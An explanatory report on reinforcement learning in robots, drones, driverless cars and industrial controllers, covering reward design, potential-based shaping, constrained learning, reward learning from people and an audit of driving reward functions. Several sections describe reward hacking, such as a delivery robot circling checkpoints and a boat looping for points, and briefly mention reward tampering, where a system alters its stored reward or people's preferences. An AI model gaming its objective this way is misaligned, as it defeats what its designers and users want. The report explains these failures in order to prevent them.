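# Reinforcement learning in autonomous systems: good practice and how safety lessons are shared

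## What is reinforcement learning, and what changes when it runs a machine in the world?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and reward, without being shown the right move. The program tries an action, a formula gives the result a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers made the method famous with board games and video games. Engineers now use it in walking robots, racing drones, driverless cars, factory controllers and software that carries out tasks on its own.

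In this report, an autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses its own actions over many steps without a person approving each one. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, ENEOS Materials and the equipment maker Yokogawa trained a controller to adjust valves on a distillation column. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller became autonomous only after that, when it began setting the valves itself within fixed limits. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, describes both stages.

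### A delivery robot and its vocabulary

For a small wheeled robot that carries parcels across a campus, the state is the whole situation at one moment: where the robot is, how full its battery is, and who is walking nearby. An action is what the robot does next, such as changing speed or direction. The policy is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A Markov decision process combines the states and actions with a reward and the probabilities that one state follows another.

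The reward function is the formula that gives the learner a number at each step. Here the designer chooses 1 point for each checkpoint along the route and 10 points for arriving at the right door. The checkpoint points are a shaping reward: they guide learning rather than measure the outcome. Without them, a robot that starts out moving at random would almost never reach the door, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

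The learner tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory:

G = Σ γ^t r_t = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) keeps γ strictly below 1, so that the sum stays finite even if the run never ends. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also allows γ = 1, which works when every run ends. With γ = 1, the robot earns 3 + 10 = 13 points for a delivery past 3 checkpoints.

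For smaller values of the discount factor γ, discounting acts roughly like a time limit of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99 (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*).

Training then repeats one cycle, often millions of times. The algorithm runs the current policy, works out which actions led to more return than expected, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make those actions more likely.

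### Reward hacking

Suppose the designer forgot to specify that each checkpoint counts only once. The robot can then turn back and collect the same checkpoint every 4 steps. Circling for 100 steps earns 25 points, nearly twice what the delivery earns, but the parcel is never delivered. A learner that maximises return will tend to circle, even though the algorithm has not malfunctioned.

Small choices in the setup determine whether the flaw shows. Circling and delivering earn the same score at 52 steps, so trial runs that stop at 50 would not reveal the problem. If the checkpoints and the door were 4 steps apart and every run ended at step 100, the robot could score even higher by circling until step 88, then finishing the route and reaching the door at the last moment, for 34 points. It would then deliver the parcel in every run, so counting deliveries alone would not reveal the circling.

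Discounting also changes the totals. On the same layout, with γ = 0.99, 100 steps of circling still beat a prompt delivery, by 15.5 points to 11.3. With γ = 0.9, the delivery scores higher, by 3.2 to 1.9. But that discount also shrinks the 10 points for a door 60 steps away to less than 0.02 at the outset, so the robot would gain almost nothing by setting off on a long route.

Circling for points is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward function in a way its designer did not intend. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for the same thing, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective but misses its purpose. A separate measure, the task metric, is needed to track what people want from the task. For the delivery robot, it might be the share of parcels delivered to the right door on time. When a system hacks its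 reward, the return rises while the task metric stays flat or falls. A weak learner might never discover circling and would simply deliver the parcels. For that reason, Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specification to matter more as learning algorithms improve.

Two different mistakes can produce the same 25 points. In the version above, the designer wrote the wrong formula. Comparing the code with the written design would not reveal the mistake, because the code follows the design exactly. In another version, the design is sound ("each checkpoint counts once"), but the program erases its record of visited checkpoints whenever the robot drives out of radio range. This is an implementation error, and comparing the code with the design would reveal it.

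Real cases include both design errors and software faults, though the two are not always easy to separate. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over. The design was also at fault in a boat-racing game, where repeated shaping rewards led the boat to go round in circles. In another case, a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground by exploiting a bug in the simulator. The goal was reasonable and the simulator was faulty, but Krakovna and colleagues prefer to blame the designer's unstated assumptions about the physics. They treat reward tampering as a separate problem, in which a system changes the stored reward itself or changes people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

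### What a real machine adds

A simulated robot can crash ten thousand times for the price of the electricity. In 2019 three Google and DeepMind researchers tried to write down everything that this convenience had hidden. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, named nine difficulties. The list is history by now, but papers of 2026 still build on it. In its original order, with the delivery robot as the example:

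1. Learning from old logs. Often the only data come from whatever controlled the system before, so the robot would have to start from trips that a human operator drove.
2. Few samples. There may be only one machine, it runs no faster than real time, and each exploratory mistake happens on an actual pavement.
3. Large state and action spaces. Many sensors and motors make for far more combinations than the learner can try.
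4. Safety limits. Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings, during learning as well as afterwards. Logs rarely contain violations, so they hold few examples of what to avoid. The paper allows for a backup controller that takes over, but holds that the policy should not rely on it.
5. Partial sensing and a changing world. No sensor reports the wear in a wheel motor, so the same command slowly comes to produce a different movement.
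6. Unclear or competing goals. Owners often discover what they care about only after the system has optimised something else. Speed, battery use and the comfort of pedestrians pull in different directions.
7. Explanation. The people who run the robot want to know what it is likely to do, and after an accident they need to know why it happened.
8. Decisions in real time. A robot's policy may have milliseconds to produce an action, a building controller minutes.
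9. Delays. Brakes bite late, and a customer's complaint may arrive the next day.

The sixth and seventh items involve people whose interests a game-playing system doesn't have to serve. A campus robot has an owner, an operator, customers and passers-by, and its reward, a single number, has to reflect all their interests. For this reason, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that much of the practical work is talking with the system's owners about goals and limits.

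Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) published a longer version within a year, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They turned every difficulty on the list except explanation into adjustable simulated tasks and trained two leading algorithms of the day on them. Performance broke down quickly, even under mild disturbances. Those algorithms are now old and the tests were all in simulation, so the result is better evidence that these difficulties matter than of how hard they are today.

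The original 2019 paper held that a good simulator rarely exists, so learning must happen on the real system. This is no longer true for walking robots. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) reports that most low-level control policies now train primarily in simulation. Engineers then run the policy on the physical machine, a step called sim-to-real transfer. To prepare the policy for differences between the simulator and the real machine, they vary the simulated masses, frictions and other properties during training. The resulting policy copes with a range of conditions but suits no particular robot perfectly. Frey and colleagues also mention situations that current simulators can't reproduce, such as feet tangling in vegetation and ground giving way.

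A simulator can also match the real machine well on one measure and poorly on another. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory. Over two days, the simulator's energy totals came within 5 or 6 percent of the measured ones. The controller kept the real network stable, but still ran it markedly less well than the simulated one.

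Gazi and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the fields that got past these obstacles tend to be those where the learner can practise at length, on the real thing or on a faithful simulator, and where the world changes little between training and use. These conditions hold on a racing track but not very well on a busy pavement.

### How much of the machine is learned

Many autonomous systems use reinforcement learning for only part of their behaviour. Engineers may train a whole controller or a single component, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) sorts robots partly on this basis. When a machine that uses reinforcement learning for only some of its behaviour fails, the reward function is one of several possible causes.

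Legged robots show a typical arrangement. In the designs that Frey and colleagues review, a learned policy picks target positions for the joints about 50 to 200 times a second. Conventional motor controllers then turn these targets into forces, while separate higher-level modules usually handle mapping and route planning. The company RIVR has used legged robots to carry parcels and food from a van to people's doors. This closely resembles the running example, although RIVR combines autonomy with remote operation by people.

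In drones, the learned part of the system can be larger. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world-champion pilots. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) explain that they used reinforcement learning to train one small network, which sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. They did not use it to train the vision system or the software that estimates the drone's position. Lap times in simulation matched the real ones closely, but crash rates did not, because the simulator left out errors in the vision-based position estimate. The drone's flexible camera mount also shifted after knocks and repairs, a hidden change that the team had to correct by recalibrating from flight recordings. By contrast, the racing drones in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement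 Learning* (2026) use a conventional controller for the final step, converting the policy's thrust and rotation commands into motor speeds.

Reinforcement learning for city driving has advanced quickly. In 2024 Tang and colleagues found it only in simulation or in tightly confined field tests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving software that learns from rewards and penalties in a simulator and from corrected versions of real trips, while a separate layer in the car checks each planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the checking layer also uses reinforcement learning. Both are the company's own accounts, and neither reports how much reinforcement learning contributed to the result. *DriveZero* (2026) gives more detail on a much smaller trial, in which a policy trained without human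 demonstrations drove in dense city traffic while other modules detected objects, mapped the road and supplied the goal points.

Most industrial reinforcement learning controllers run on top of older controllers. The policy that Lademann and colleagues study decides every three minutes which heat sources to run and at what setting. Existing controllers still work the pumps and valves, and a rule-based program takes over if the storage temperature leaves its permitted range. The ENEOS column has run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to the company's account in Control Global. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's often-cited data-centre cooling as an example unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning and not predictive control, an older technique that plans ahead with a model.

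Software agents act on live systems and on people, though they have no moving parts to wear out. Gazi and colleagues discuss health apps that use readings such as heart rate and reported stress to decide whether to send someone a prompt at a given moment. A person who gets too many badly timed prompts deletes the app, which ends the learning. The other main kind of software agent is built on a language model and works through a task on a computer one command at a time. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text, then refine it with reinforcement learning. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes driving researchers who have adopted the same approach. They start with a policy that already drives competently and use rewards to improve it.

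## How should a reward function be written?

Awarding points at checkpoints taught the delivery robot the wrong behavior. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, advise against such rewards. They say a reward should specify what the learner is to achieve and leave the method open. For the robot, that means 10 points for delivering the parcel to the right door and none along the way. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox condenses the rule to "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

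Knox gives the example of a learner that has to reach a goal square on a grid as quickly as possible. If the learner loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the goal, the return is the negative of the time taken, so maximising it minimises the time. If the designer instead gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for other steps, the learner can raise its return forever by stepping back and forth without arriving. Subtracting 1 point for each step that doesn't lead towards the goal removes that incentive, but this works only while the designer is right about which steps those are, and it fails as soon as someone moves the goal.

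In his slides, Knox suggests that the designer of a reward function start with the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure. The designer then finds a quantity for each that adds up step by step to the final outcome, combines these quantities in a weighted sum, and adjusts the weights until the resulting ranking of outcomes matches the one people hold. Knox calls this a sketch and says that the field has no best practices yet.

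Knox would also score the task without discounting if its runs come to an end. Driving software often acts every tenth of a second. At γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value, and one 46 seconds away for a hundredth, so a discounted score gives too little weight to arriving safely. The learning algorithm may still need a discount to train stably, so he keeps two discount factors, one for scoring and one for learning.

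Practitioners break the textbook rule because, as with the delivery robot, rewards for success alone come too rarely to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, note that Sutton and Barto themselves give one of their example learners a bonus for exploring. In autonomous driving, Knox reports, 13 of 19 papers added shaping rewards, such as one for staying near the centre of the lane. He and his colleagues could fully reconstruct eight of those reward functions. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the task reward or used a method known to leave the task unchanged.

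### Shaping that leaves the task alone

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward on every lap. According to Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, this failure prompted the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) published in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

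The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s', the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

and the learner trains on the task reward plus F. Moving to a better state earns points, and moving back costs them. Take γ = 1 and add up the shaping rewards over a trajectory from s_0 to s_N:

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

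When the differences in potential along a path are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. On a closed loop, the first and last states are the same, so the total is zero.

For the delivery robot, the potential can be the number of checkpoints behind it on the route. The robot gains 1 point when it passes a checkpoint and loses 1 point when it goes back past one. Circling for 100 steps, at 4 steps per circle, therefore earns 0 points instead of 25. The reward still guides the robot, because it earns a point as soon as it first passes each checkpoint.

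With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero and only −Φ(s_0) remains. This term is the same for every policy from a given start state, so it can't change which policy is best.

Bahrpeyma points out that a robot can earn shaping reward in a loop, although people sometimes conclude that it can't. Suppose the potential is minus the expected number of steps to the door, and the robot stands still 10 steps away with γ = 0.99. Each time step earns it 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points, and the discounted total over an endless wait is 10 points. Walking to the door, where the potential is 0, also earns exactly 10 points of shaping, plus the reward for the delivery, so the robot gains no advantage by waiting.

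Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, explains that a designer can choose a potential by approximating the return that the best policy would get from each state. On a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80 percent of the time and every step loses 1 point, Ng, Harada and Russell used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that a bad guess may waste training time but does not change the ranking of policies. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment.

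In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for learners that keep a table of how good each action is in each state, shaping has exactly the same effect on learning as filling in the table with the potentials before training. This also shows why the method is safe, since the designer's knowledge is a starting guess that experience can overwrite. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks.

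*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes shaping in general as changing the reward without altering the best policy. That is true of potential-based shaping, but it is far too generous a description of what the driving papers did.

### What happens when a run stops

Real training runs end, and the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) then matters because it depends on where the robot finishes. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. From a start with potential 0, the first state scores 100 + 10γ and the second scores 1000γ, so the learner learns to choose the state with no reward for any γ above about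 0.1.

His remedy is to set the potential to zero at whatever state a run stops in, including when the run hits its time limit, a case designers can easily miss. Suppose the delivery robot's potential rises by 4 points at each checkpoint and drops to zero only at the door, with γ = 1. A robot that parks beyond the third checkpoint until time runs out keeps 12 points of shaping reward, while one that delivers the parcel loses those points and ends with 10. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit removes the parked robot's 12 points.

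*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that, with this remedy, every trajectory that misses the goal gets the same return when only the goal carries a task reward. A robot that almost reached the door scores no better than one that never left the depot, although their steps still carry different rewards. The paper's method keeps the final potentials, and so gives up the general guarantee.

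Many current systems also update the potential while the learner trains. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if each step uses the potential as it stood when the robot left a state and as it stood when the robot arrived at the next. Learning programs often store old steps and reuse them, and Bahrpeyma warns that if a program refreshes only the arrival half of a stored reward, the terms stop cancelling. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a published method of converting other bonuses into potential form that turned out to change the best policy. The researchers who found the fault proposed shrinking the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

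Potential-based shaping does not fix a bad task reward. If the robot earns its 10 points at any door, shaping will preserve that wrong goal. The theorem also concerns only the best possible policy, and a neural network with limited training may learn a different one.

### Penalties and limits

Some requirements restrict how a robot does its job. Suppose the delivery robot can drive fast or carefully. Driving fast, it makes 12 deliveries an hour and passes dangerously close to a pedestrian 3 times. Driving carefully, it makes 9 deliveries an hour with 0.5 close passes. The usual approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward. At 1 point per delivery and 2 points off per close pass, fast driving scores 12 − 6 = 6 and careful driving scores 9 − 1 = 8, so the robot learns to drive carefully.

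Then the company doubles the points for a delivery during a busy season. Fast driving now scores 24 − 6 = 18 and careful driving scores 18 − 1 = 17, so the robot has become dangerous even though nobody changed the penalty. A penalty sets a trade-off against the other rewards, so its effect depends on every other number in the formula.

A constraint keeps the cost separate. With G for the return, C for the total cost over a run and d for the limit, the task becomes

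maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E means the average over many runs. With d set at 1 close pass an hour, fast driving breaks the limit however much a delivery is worth. Somebody still has to choose d, but a campus safety officer can argue about one close pass an hour much more easily than about 2 points per pass.

Learning algorithms usually handle the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), which acts as an adjustable price on the cost:

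L = E[G] − λ(E[C] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm improves the policy at the current λ, then raises λ if the average cost is above d and lowers it if the cost is below d. A fixed penalty uses the same formula but keeps λ at the value the designer guessed. At the original 1 point per delivery, the robot drives fast while λ is low, so the cost exceeds the limit and the algorithm raises λ. Once λ passes 1.2, careful driving scores higher, so the cost falls below the limit and the algorithm lowers λ again.

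At exactly 1.2, the two ways of driving score the same. If these are the only two available, the best solution the formula allows is to drive fast one hour in five, which gives 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 close pass an hour and 9.6 deliveries. The robot meets its limit on average, but pedestrians still face three close passes in every fifth hour. An average limit suits motor wear much better than injury to people, where a separate component that can block individual actions makes more sense. The multiplier is also adjusted partly in response to violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a pavement. For things people would trade against speed, such as battery use, a plain penalty is fine.

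### Rewards learned from people

If people find it hard to write down what they want, a program can try to infer it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program watches someone perform the task well, then searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would score highly. Many reward functions fit, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. The theorem behind potential-based shaping also implies that two rewards that differ only by such shaping have the same best policies, so a program can't tell them apart from optimal behaviour alone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends that theorem to work out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, and cites evidence that demonstrations from several tasks reduce the ambiguity.

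Comparisons are often easier to collect than demonstrations. People look at two trajectories, A and B, and pick the better one. The program then fits a reward function to their choices, commonly with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G_A − G_B)))

where G_A and G_B are the returns of the two trajectories under the fitted reward. Equal returns predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that people choose A about 88 percent of the time. The fitted reward is an estimate, though, and it is most reliable near the trajectories that people compared. A learner that maximises it will look for high scores anywhere, including places where the estimate is too high. That is reward hacking again, with a learned formula in place of a handwritten one. Knox also thinks that a well-written reward can take a system beyond anything people could demonstrate or recognise in a comparison.

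Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that the designer did write, and treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted. Their example is a robot whose designer tested it on grass and dirt and never thought of lava. A reward that ignores lava and one that punishes it produce identical behaviour on a map with no lava. The robot should therefore consider both plausible, whichever one the designer typed in. In their model, the probability that a designer writes a given reward, when the true reward is known, is proportional to

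exp(β × the true return of the behaviour it produces in the training environment)

where β expresses how good the designer is at the job. The program works backwards from the written reward to a range of possible true ones, and the robot plans for the worst of them.

In simulated grids where 5 percent of the test squares were lava, robots that planned this way largely avoided it, although the designer's reward had not covered lava. They did less well when a classifier first assigned every square to a familiar terrain type, because it could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. The calculation requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, which is hard to scale, and it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the program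 already has. Their model also treats designers' mistakes as more or less random.

### How experts write rewards in practice

Booth and colleagues found that the mistakes follow a pattern. They first surveyed 24 experienced practitioners, and 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, changing the formula repeatedly after watching what the trained system did. For eight of the driving papers that Knox and his colleagues reviewed, the researchers described their process by email, and all eight reward functions had been designed this way.

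Booth and colleagues studied this with a small game called Hungry Thirsty. A learner has 200 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and the task metric is the count of those steps. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

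Booth and colleagues let each number take one of nine values. Removing combinations that plainly favoured staying at the water left 5,196 reward functions. They trained 10 learners on each one under every setting and ranked the reward functions by the task metric. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the learner's estimates, changed the ranking almost completely. Agreement between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. One reward function averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger over all of training with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8.

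Switching between four learning algorithms had a similar effect on a smaller set of 107 reward functions. The closest agreement was 0.25, between two related algorithms, PPO and A2C. For both, the best reward function in the set was the plain task metric, as the textbook recommends.

These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. The scores add up performance throughout training, so they reflect how quickly a learner improves as well as how well it behaves at the end. Chance differences between 10 learners also make a ranking less reliable. But the most extreme cases held up when Booth and colleagues repeated them with 1,000 learners each, or 30 for the slower algorithms.

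They then gave 30 experts an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. The experts had research experience with reinforcement learning or had taken an in-depth course, and most were doctoral students. Nearly all (97 percent) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards encoded the task, meaning that the best policy under them was also best by the task metric. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 14 encoded the task and 16 (53 percent) did not.

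The widely quoted figure of 68 percent for overfitting refers to 15 of 22 people, out of 30 participants in total. These 22 had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. Booth and colleagues counted a reward function as overfitted if the same person had earlier tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

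### Judging each step on its own

Most of the invalid rewards came from ranking the four situations from best to worst and giving each a number to match, which about 83 percent of participants did. One of them gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both. Under this reward, the learner's best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. The ranking looks sensible for single moments, but the learner adds up the numbers over the whole run.

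With food and water 9 steps apart, a lucky trip might consist of 9 steps to the food at 0.3 points each, 10 steps of eating at 1 point each, and 9 thirsty steps back at −1 each. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water gets more, about 0.3 per step, while doing nothing useful.

Only about 30 percent of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the learner at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for exactly that state. It failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Knox wonders whether the word "reward" is to blame, since it leads people to grade each moment. The finding supports inverse reward design's treatment of a written reward as a clue to what the designer wants, but undermines its assumption that designers' errors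 are random.

### When trial and error is reasonable

Tuning a reward through repeated tests with one algorithm can still be reasonable. Few designers can foresee everything a learner will find, and Ibrahim and colleagues call repeated testing of the reward essential. An engineer who needs one working policy for one machine also loses little if the reward suits only one algorithm, as long as it encodes the task. In the experiment, tuning the reward this way was arguably part of the job, because a 10-dollar bonus depended on how well each participant's own combination performed. Overfitting does more harm when a researcher uses the same reward to compare algorithms, or when a company retrains the machine with a newer algorithm.

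The study also covers only one small grid, where everyone knew the task metric. Its percentages therefore don't indicate how often a robotics company gets a reward wrong, although a harder task seems unlikely to make experts more accurate.

Two kinds of revision fit the recommendations of Booth, Knox and their colleagues. Designers can correct the task reward when a trained system's behavior reveals that the reward measures the wrong outcome, as when the delivery robot collects points at the wrong door. They can also tune a separate training reward as freely as a learning rate, provided they judge the result by a task reward they leave unchanged. Booth and colleagues therefore want the reward function defined twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Knox suggests plotting the returns from both rewards during training. If the return from the training reward keeps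 climbing while the return from the task reward stalls, the learner has started to exploit the training reward instead of improving at the task.

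## How can a flawed reward function be caught?

A designer can catch many mistakes in a reward function before training by imagining a few trajectories, adding up the reward along each one and comparing the totals. Watching trained policies is slower and reveals a flaw only if some policy exploits it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, proposed eight checks, several of which use this kind of arithmetic, and applied them to published research on driverless cars.

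### The eight checks

A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning that it may have one.

1. Unsafe shaping. The designer looks for terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result. Any such term needs a method that leaves the task unchanged, such as potential-based shaping, or a good argument for doing without one.
2. Order of preference. If people agree that one trajectory is better than another, the better one should have the higher return.
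3. Tolerance of risk. The designer works out how often the car could crash before staying parked would score better, and compares that rate with what people accept.
4. Loopholes. When a trained policy does something odd, the designer calculates the return of that trajectory, then the return of the same trajectory with the odd part taken out. The delivery robot scores more by circling than by simply delivering the parcel, so its reward function pays for the circling.
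5. Missing outcomes. A reward function that leaves out passenger comfort gives a smooth ride and a violent one the same score. An earlier preprint, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, treated this failure as only a warning.
6. Double counting. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both charge for the same dented bumper.
7. Trial-and-error design. Repeated tuning can fit the reward to one algorithm, as Booth and colleagues later confirmed.
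8. Incomplete description. If a paper omits the discount factor or the rules for ending a run, its authors may not have thought them through.

The first check depends on distinguishing a shaping reward from a real part of the task, and the two can look alike. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian, and a penalty for using fuel can discourage it from accelerating out of danger. But the owner pays for fuel, and if the weights are right, the penalty for a crash will far outweigh the penalty for the fuel needed to avoid it. Nobody has a comparable interest in the number of lane changes, so there is no benefit in giving up some safety to avoid them.

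### A crash or a parked car

To test whether a reward function ranks trajectories as people would, Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They assume that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car.

The reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, fails this test badly. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It takes off 2 points for moving entirely into the opposite lane and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a route of 1 km, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h, having swerved into the other lane, earns

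500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501 points

and a parked car earns 0.

The same comparison can expose less obvious faults. Suppose a reward function measures progress as the share of the route covered. One company's driverless taxis always stop halfway, while another's complete half of their trips and cancel the rest before they start. Both companies average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather ride with the second, as would most people.

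A reward function can put the crash below the parked car and still encourage reckless driving. Say that a successful trip returns 100 points, staying parked returns 0, and crashing halfway returns −900. The order is right. But a car that sets off doesn't know how the trip will end, so the designer also has to ask how likely success must be before setting off is worthwhile. Let p be the probability of success at which driving and parking score the same:

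G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

0 = 100p − 900(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.9, so under this reward function, driving has a higher expected reward than parking as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash.

A distance is easier to judge than a probability. At the point of indifference, the car completes p/(1 − p) full trips for every crash, plus half of the trip on which it crashes, so

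km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

On a 10 km route, that is (9 + 0.5) × 10 = 95 km per crash.

Now suppose the designer wants driving to beat parking only if the car can cover a million kilometres per crash. The ratio p/(1 − p) must then be 99,999.5. Rearranging the indifference equation gives

p/(1 − p) = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(idle))

and with 0 for parking and 100 for success, G(crash) has to be −9,999,950. The designer must make a crash about 11,000 times as costly as before.

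A penalty of 10 million against a gain of 100 can be reasonable if the points stand for money. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing driving rewards in a currency, so that designers can add up different outcomes without inventing weights. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020.

### Why a realistic penalty hampers learning

Early in training, a policy crashes often. With the larger penalty, a policy that crashes on every second trip averages about −5 million points per trip. After a great deal of practice it might crash only once in 1,000 trips, but it would still average about −9,900. Staying parked always scores 0, so it is the best choice given the learner's results so far, and the learner is likely to settle on it. A parked car then gains none of the experience it would need to drive better.

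Tests of a trained policy can also miss rare crashes. A policy that crashes once in 100,000 trips has roughly a 90 percent chance of completing 10,000 trips without a crash, in which case its record would look no worse than that of a policy that never crashes.

Knox and colleagues object to a lenient crash penalty because the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. The penalty would have to change as the car improves, whereas the definition of the task should stay the same. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, as some driving researchers now do. Alternatively, a team can write the true reward function with a realistic crash penalty, train with a much smaller one, and gradually raise it to the full value. This is a form of shaping, but it disappears by the end of training, so training ends with the true reward.

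The argument is sound, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and list a practical demonstration as future work. In the example above, even a starting policy that crashes once in 1,000 trips would score lower than a parked car, so success would probably depend mostly on the gradual increase.

### The driving audit

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020, most of them at leading conferences on robotics or machine learning. They found that 13 of the papers clearly used shaping rewards and two more arguably did. They chose 10 of the 19 for closer study and wrote to the researchers for missing details. Collisions appeared impossible in one of the 10, which left nine reward functions to test for crashes.

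Seven of the nine reward functions gave the halfway crash a higher return than the parked car. The other two ranked these outcomes correctly but tolerated a great deal of risk. One, from a study of crossing road junctions, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and returns 0.8, a crash returns −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same expected return when the probability of a successful crossing is p = 0.83, or about one crash in every six crossings. On a 20-metre route, that is 0.11 km per crash.

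The strictest of the nine reward functions, from a study of driving through crowds, had a limit of about one crash in 26 trips, or one every 1.02 km.

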